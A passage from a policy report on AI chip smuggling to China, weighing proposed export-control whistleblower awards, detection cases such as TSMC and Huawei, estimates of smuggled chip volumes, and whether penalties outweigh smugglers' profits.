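The 40 servers in Kuala Lumpur are worth about $11.3 million. If the reseller is a shell company, BIS could fine it up to $22.6 million, which would make the award as much as $6.8 million. But the owner can close the company and move its money, and BIS has no simple way to collect a fine in Malaysia. Because the award is 10 to 30 percent of what BIS collects, the manager would get nothing if BIS collected nothing, even if the manager's information was perfect and BIS proved the whole case.

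Customs officers might still seize the servers, and a U.S. court could order their forfeiture if they were within U.S. jurisdiction. The Senate's text lists forfeiture among the results the program should reward people for. But its award clause requires a fine and bases the award on the fine alone, so the manager would apparently receive nothing for the seized servers.

The House amendment would help only slightly. It would also base awards on fines, but the Secretary could pay a discretionary award for a "related action" by another U.S. agency after a successful export case. A Justice Department forfeiture might qualify.

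| Outcome of the tip | Fine collected | Property forfeited | Senate text | House amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company pays a penalty like Applied Materials' | $252.5 million | None | Up to $75.8 million, at the Secretary's discretion | $25.3 million to $75.8 million |
| The shell company disappears | $0 | None | $0 | $0 |
| The shell company disappears, but officials seize the servers | $0 | $11.3 million | $0 | Possibly a discretionary award |
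| The American supplier pays a fine equal to the servers' value | $11.3 million | None | Up to $3.4 million, at the Secretary's discretion | $1.1 million to $3.4 million |

The last row describes the manager's best chance of an award. The bill would reward information that leads to a fine on any person who violated the rules, so she would not need to know what the supplier knew. If her serial numbers led BIS to an American company that had ignored red flags, a fine on that company could qualify her for an award.

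Congress could fix part of the problem by counting the net proceeds of forfeited property toward awards. At the same percentages, the seized servers would then earn her between $1.1 million and $3.4 million, before subtracting the cost of storing and selling them. Congress could also allow a modest fixed award for a tip that stops a shipment, because an early tip may prevent the violation that would have led to a fine.

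### Evidence from securities law

The SEC's whistleblower program, which Congress created in 2010, had awarded more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025, according to Grunewald. Because each award is 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, he estimates that whistleblowers contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million after their reports that the brokerage Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds led to a $415 million settlement. These totals show that tips contributed to large cases, but not how many of those cases the SEC would have found without tips.

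*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large U.S. companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees did so in about 17 percent of the cases, auditors in 10 percent and the SEC in 7 percent.

They then compared health care with other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, so their employees can bring False Claims Act suits. Employees uncovered 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. This suggests that the prospect of a reward encourages employees to report fraud, although health care could differ in other ways, such as by having staff who can spot false bills more easily.

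In about 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person said that after reporting they were fired, quit under pressure or were given significantly different duties.

In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether the SEC's awards deterred fraud. They used as a comparison group companies that were already exposed to state whistleblower laws because state pension funds owned their shares. The new federal awards changed less for these companies. Berger and Lee estimated that the program cut the likelihood of accounting fraud at the other companies by 12 to 22 percent. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because they had to infer fraud from cases that came to light and from warning signs in company accounts.

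The finding that insiders respond to money probably applies to chip smuggling too. A smuggler who has to recruit brokers, forwarders and people to change labels would have to worry that any of them might report the scheme for an award.

The deterrence results apply best to large server makers and distributors because, like the companies in the securities studies, they have assets, a reputation and future business to lose. A reseller set up to handle a few shipments has much less to lose, and BIS may never collect a penalty from it. IAPS replies that many of the companies involved in diversion do have a presence in the United States, and that foreign ones often depend on American banks or suppliers. This is a good reason to expect the program to work against large companies, but it doesn't help the manager whose employer is a shell company.

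### Objections to rewards

Large awards could bring many weak tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. BIS would have to decide within 60 days whether each report was credible. If tips arrived at the rate of the Justice Department's pilot, 30 to 60 a week, and each took the full 60 days, BIS would have roughly 260 to 510 reports waiting at any time. The bill lets the Commerce Department ban people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible, and the Senate's perjury rule should discourage made-up reports. But someone who wants no award could still send an unsworn tip, so BIS would need staff to sort the reports quickly.

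Some companies worry that employees would report to the government instead of the internal hotline. Grunewald replies that the SEC rewards people who report internally first, and can pay them even if the company then reports itself. The Senate bill lacks that safeguard. If an employee told her company and it disclosed the violation to BIS before she did, she could lose her award because BIS would already know about it, so the bill would encourage employees to skip the hotline. The House amendment's exception for the original source should largely solve this, though there would still be no fine to share if the disclosure ended in a warning letter.

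Informants in China or Southeast Asia could face much worse than losing a job. Supporters point to anonymous reporting and confidentiality, which would help, but the bill allows disclosure of a tipster's identity when a defendant is entitled to it in a public proceeding. The department could also share the information with foreign police if satisfied with their assurances of confidentiality. An award paid years later would not protect an informant in the meantime. The bill provides no relocation or emergency help, so BIS should at least warn tipsters abroad about these risks before asking for their names.

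BIS may also have too few investigators to follow up more leads. It has only 25 enforcement officials abroad, and its caseload at home is growing. IAPS argues that insiders would provide better leads, with documents that save investigators time, and notes that BIS's budget is growing. But until the fund received its first large fine, BIS would have to move staff from other work to review tips.

Letting BIS spend the fund's leftover money on enforcement could also give it a reason to seek excessive fines. IAPS supports the bill but recommends using the fund only for awards and running the program. That would remove most of the incentive, but BIS would then need Congress to pay for any investigations that did not begin with a tip.

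Some people worry that employees might stage violations to collect awards. Grunewald responds that if a group staged a violation and paid a $10 million fine, its informant would get back at most $3 million. A dishonest employee could still profit by tricking an employer into a violation, because the employer would pay the fine. Grunewald knows of no such case in other award programs, and BIS could refuse to pay the award if it discovered the trick.

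## How cases came to light and how much is missed

Awards may persuade more insiders to talk, but outsiders have uncovered some diversion by examining the hardware, the trade records or the websites where Chinese dealers advertise. Although laboratories, reporters and think tanks cannot demand a company's documents or search a warehouse, they have uncovered one of the largest known cases and supplied most of the evidence behind estimates of how much smuggling goes undetected.

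### TSMC and Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor that competes with Nvidia's chips. The firm found that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had made the main computing die. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when tighter U.S. rules took effect.

A teardown like this can identify the foundry, whatever name appears on the package, because each foundry's process leaves recognizable structures in the silicon. Only the foundry's records can show who ordered the die. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* cites a Reuters report that Sophgo, a Chinese chip-design firm, had ordered a chip closely resembling Huawei's. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denies any link to Huawei.

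TSMC disclosed in its annual report that it had notified U.S. and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company. TSMC said at the time that it followed all export rules and was not aware of being under investigation, according to Taipei Times (2024). Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules.

U.S. officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had them all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) put the number at nearly three million. Huawei's later 910C processor combines two dies, so 2 million dies would make at most 1 million 910Cs. According to the letter,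 TechInsights found TSMC parts in the 910C in October 2025, a year after TSMC stopped the shipments, so Huawei had presumably built up a stock.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC received roughly $500 million for the wafers, the silicon discs from which a foundry cuts dies. The House Select Committee on China cited this estimate in its August 2026 letter. The $1 billion penalty that TSMC reportedly faces is twice that amount. The 2025 letter praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, but the August 2026 letter still called the penalty "potential" and mentioned no settlement.

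If TSMC was the first to tell BIS in October 2024, it could earn credit for self-disclosure, which in an egregious case would halve the highest base penalty, from $1 billion to $500 million. The public accounts don't establish whether BIS heard first from TSMC or from someone who knew about the teardown.

### What reporters and researchers found

Dealers in China are fairly easy to find because they want customers and selling restricted chips is not illegal there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, and The New York Times found a similar number. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst, told the House science committee in written testimony that reporters from The Information had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100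 million.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) calculates that the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. A dealer can advertise chips it hopes to buy later, and several dealers can advertise the same ones.

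Government records are more reliable but reveal much less. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in Chinese public institutions' purchases over about six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS also traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026) cautions that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

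Loan documents can be unusually precise, since a lender wants to know exactly what it can seize. They led Bloomberg to the restricted rack in Shanghai, which held 72 Blackwell chips. Gigabyte says it had sent the rack to Malaysia legally as a sample unit, according to The Rakyat Post. Chinese financing filings also describe the AI developer Moonshot AI as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes them, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

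AI models can also contain clues about the chips used to train them. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of several openly released Chinese models. He found signs that developers had trained some of them on Blackwell chips. The method may identify the type of chip but not its location, and the developers could have rented the chips in Malaysia.

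Trade statistics suggest a larger flow than the known cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a Chinese importer has less reason to hide a server from customs than a Malaysian exporter does. But countries usually record imports by origin and exports by destination, so China may also have counted ordinary Malaysian-made servers that arrived through Singapore or Hong Kong.

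### The main cases side by side

In the table, "delay" is the time from the first alleged shipment, or the earliest dated order, to the charges. "Not public" means the detail does not appear in official summaries or the main press accounts.

| Case | Alleged value | Shipments | Charges | Delay | First source of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore servers | More than $390 million | 2024 | February 2025 | Up to 14 months | Anonymous tip |
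| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | 34 months | Not public |
| Janford Realtor | Nearly $4 million in payments | September 2023 to November 2025 | November 2025 | 26 months | Not public |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | 14 months | Not public |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion in sales, with $510 million specifically alleged to have reached China | 2024 and 2025 | March 2026 | Up to 26 months | Not public |
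| Earthmade | More than $300 million | 2023 and 2024 | September 2026 | At least 32 months | Not public |
| TSMC and Sophgo | About $500 million | 2023 and 2024 | None | None | Outside teardown |
| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion in purchases, with no proven diversion | 2023 to 2025 | None | None | Commerce Department monitoring |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | $12.2 million | October 2026 | None reported | None | Customs inspection |

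In the airport case, Malaysian customs officers stopped in transit a shipment of 30 AI servers declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). They linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June that involved 72 servers. The 30 servers had come from another Asian country, so U.S. export filings would not cover that shipment.

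In four of the six charged cases, up to two years, or longer, passed before prosecutors filed charges. Investigators may have noticed the diversion sooner. In Operation Gatekeeper, BIS detained goods ten months before prosecutors announced the case, and agents may spend many months collecting evidence in secret. But customers in China would have had the chips throughout, and two years is a large part of an AI chip's useful life.

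The table cannot show which detection method works best, because the four known sources are all different and the first source is unknown in all five U.S. prosecutions. Prosecutors have reasons not to disclose it, such as protecting an informant or keeping a bank's report secret.

Known cases also give a misleading picture of smuggling in general, because some schemes are more likely to be caught than others. If each shipment had a 5 percent chance of exposing the scheme, a smuggler who sent two shipments would face about a 10 percent chance of getting caught, while one who sent 20 would face about 64 percent. Long-running schemes are therefore overrepresented. So are schemes with an American company or bank account that U.S. prosecutors can reach. Recent smuggling is underrepresented. If charges often come two years after the first shipment, many schemes that began in 2025 will not become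 public until 2027 or later.

### Estimates of the total

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with different plausible inputs to produce a range of results. The simulation covered two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers abroad. In the other, cloud companies set up as fronts buy many chips directly and send some of them on.

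Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or reporters say smugglers diverted, discounts allegations that may be wrong, and scales up for cases nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each might sell. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates and converted the result into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

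| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, counted in chips | Through 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.1 million |

The middle figures are close to one another, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, Epoch AI's dealer calculation relies heavily on CNAS, and all three draw on many of the same news reports. The trade gap between China and Malaysia is more independent evidence. At the Earthmade price of $282,000 for a server, or about $35,000 per chip if each server held eight, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 90,000 chips. That estimate covers only one route and assumes that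 the whole gap consisted of restricted hardware.

Epoch AI's result depends mostly on the share of smuggling it assumes has come to light. Its median is about 25 percent, and its range is 10 to 80 percent (a note in the same report gives 60). These rates draw partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be about 190,000 if those cases were 80 percent of it, 600,000 if they were 25 percent, and 1.5 million if they were 10 percent.

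Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversion. The table counts all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro sales, although Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that half of that went somewhere other than China. For Megaspeed, the table counts about 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors could not find in 2025. Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, according to Grunewald. Without those 50,000 chips, the alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate of diversion would fall by less, because the model already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

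The six cases with criminal charges add up to about $1.4 billion if only $510 million of Super Micro's sales are counted, or $3.4 billion if all of them are. At $35,000 per chip, that is between 40,000 and 97,000 chips, or 9 to 21 percent of Epoch AI's middle estimate. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Singapore has not established where the servers in its case went.

Later figures are higher but harder to check. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, but did not publish a chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gets that number by assuming that all the chips were B200s drawing 1,000 watts each. If they were H200s and the 1.5 gigawatts covered whole servers, at about 10 kilowatts for eight chips, the total would be 1.2 million. Fernholz attributes an estimate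 of about two million chips in 2024 and 2025 to Epoch AI, well above the range in Epoch's April report.

Some published figures for smuggled chips are assumptions. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used a figure of 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026 in a comparison of U.S. and Chinese computing power. It assumed that smugglers would take 4 percent of the chips that American companies planned to produce, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

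### Whether the penalty outweighs the profit

A company that cares only about money would avoid an illegal sale if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeded the profit. Epoch AI lists one order that cost about $180 million at the manufacturer's prices and sold for $230 million in China, and another that cost $50 million and sold for $103 million. The 40 servers in the Kuala Lumpur warehouse cost $11.3 million, so a cautious markup of 30 percent, close to the lower of those two, would give the reseller a profit of $3.4 million before expenses.

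A publicly traded server maker would not normally earn the smuggler's markup. If it sells $500 million of servers to a front company at an ordinary 10 percent margin, it makes a $50 million profit. The table assumes that BIS seeks the maximum penalty, twice the value of the goods, and that the sellers keep their profits.

| | Reseller with $500,000 that BIS can reach | Reseller able to pay in full | Listed server maker |
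|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal sales | $11.3 million | $11.3 million | $500 million |
| Profit | $3.4 million | $3.4 million | $50 million |
| Most that BIS could collect | $500,000 | $22.6 million | $1 billion |
| Expected penalty at a 25 percent chance | $125,000 | $5.7 million | $250 million |
| Expected penalty at a 3 percent chance | $15,000 | $0.7 million | $30 million |
| Chance at which the penalty cancels the profit | None | 15 percent | 5 percent |

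If the small reseller has almost no assets that BIS can collect, smuggling is profitable even when BIS is certain to catch the reseller. Doubling the maximum legal penalty would not change that. Seizing the servers before they leave would make smuggling unprofitable, because the reseller would lose goods worth more than three times its expected profit.

The listed company can pay a fine, so whether it can expect to profit from diversion depends on how likely a penalty is. Even a fine of half the value of the goods, like the one Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) describes, would cost it $250 million, five times the profit. But 25 percent is almost certainly too high an estimate of the chance of a penalty, because Epoch AI's detection rate includes diversion that only reporters noticed, whereas a company pays only after BIS or prosecutors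 build a case against it. Prosecutors have mostly charged individuals so far.

A seller with a 70 percent profit margin, closer to a chip designer's, would make $350 million on the same sales and would be deterred only if it expected at least a 35 percent chance of the maximum penalty.

A sales executive may receive a bonus for a large order while the company's shareholders pay the fine years later. The executive also faces up to 20 years in prison, which a purely financial calculation leaves out, but that threat is much weaker for someone living in a country that won't extradite them.

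### Nvidia's changing account

In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged executives of an Nvidia customer, and by May several news organizations had interviewed smugglers. Jensen Huang nevertheless told reporters that month, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He could have argued more narrowly that no court had yet established where any of the servers involved went.

In October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson said that "government and media have found insignificant diversion", according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Changes Its Tune on China Chip Smuggling*. Lawmakers said that in an 11-hour House interview on December 1, Huang called smuggling a "complex problem" and would not say whether he stood by his earlier statements. Two days later, at the Senate hearing, he conceded that smuggling had happened and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according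 to The Korea Times.

He did not concede that Nvidia had done anything wrong. In his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That statement does not cover customers Nvidia only suspected, and strong suspicion can be enough under the EAR. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company. According to Hendrix's transcript, Senator Tim Scott also said at the hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

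Nvidia's earlier denials are a reason for caution when any seller says it has "no evidence" of diversion. A company that sees only its direct customers can truthfully say this for years if it doesn't look further, and looking further may lead to lost sales.

### Can controls this broad work?

CNAS argues that the government has made little effort to catch smugglers. It estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals, more than double BIS's enforcement budget, which it put at $55 million a year. It says several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, so better enforcement would probably pay for itself, though shell companies may never pay their fines. BIS's enforcement funding has since grown to $122 million.

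Enforcement is also easier if a few buyers account for most diverted chips, because BIS then doesn't need to watch every reseller in Southeast Asia. A buyer who wants 10,000 servers has to persuade a major manufacturer to supply them and explain where they will run. Small dealers are harder to catch and may be more important than they appear from the known cases, but they would need thousands of separate deals to move the same volume.

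In July 2026, Expansión cited a Financial Times report that black market prices had doubled in recent months. The rise could be due to tighter supply, which would suggest that the controls work to some extent, or to growing demand from Chinese AI companies.

Skeptics can point out that even the companies with the best records say they can't fully trace their chips. TSMC wrote in its annual report that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits* (2025). Foreign intermediaries can close one company and open another, and U.S. officials need the host government's help to visit either. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, despite three years of controls.

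These facts show that the controls fail to stop many chips, but not that they are useless. The same 660,000 H100-equivalents were only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese developers pay a large premium for them and risk losing repairs and technical support. No realistic budget will keep every restricted chip out of China, but limiting how many arrive and making the largest shipments risky seems achievable, especially where local customs officers are willing to open boxes.

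The skeptics' case is stronger for rented computing power. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power, and much of the remote access was generally considered legal until November 2026. When an operator now breaks the limit on renting to Chinese companies, inspectors won't find a server missing and customs officers have nothing to seize.
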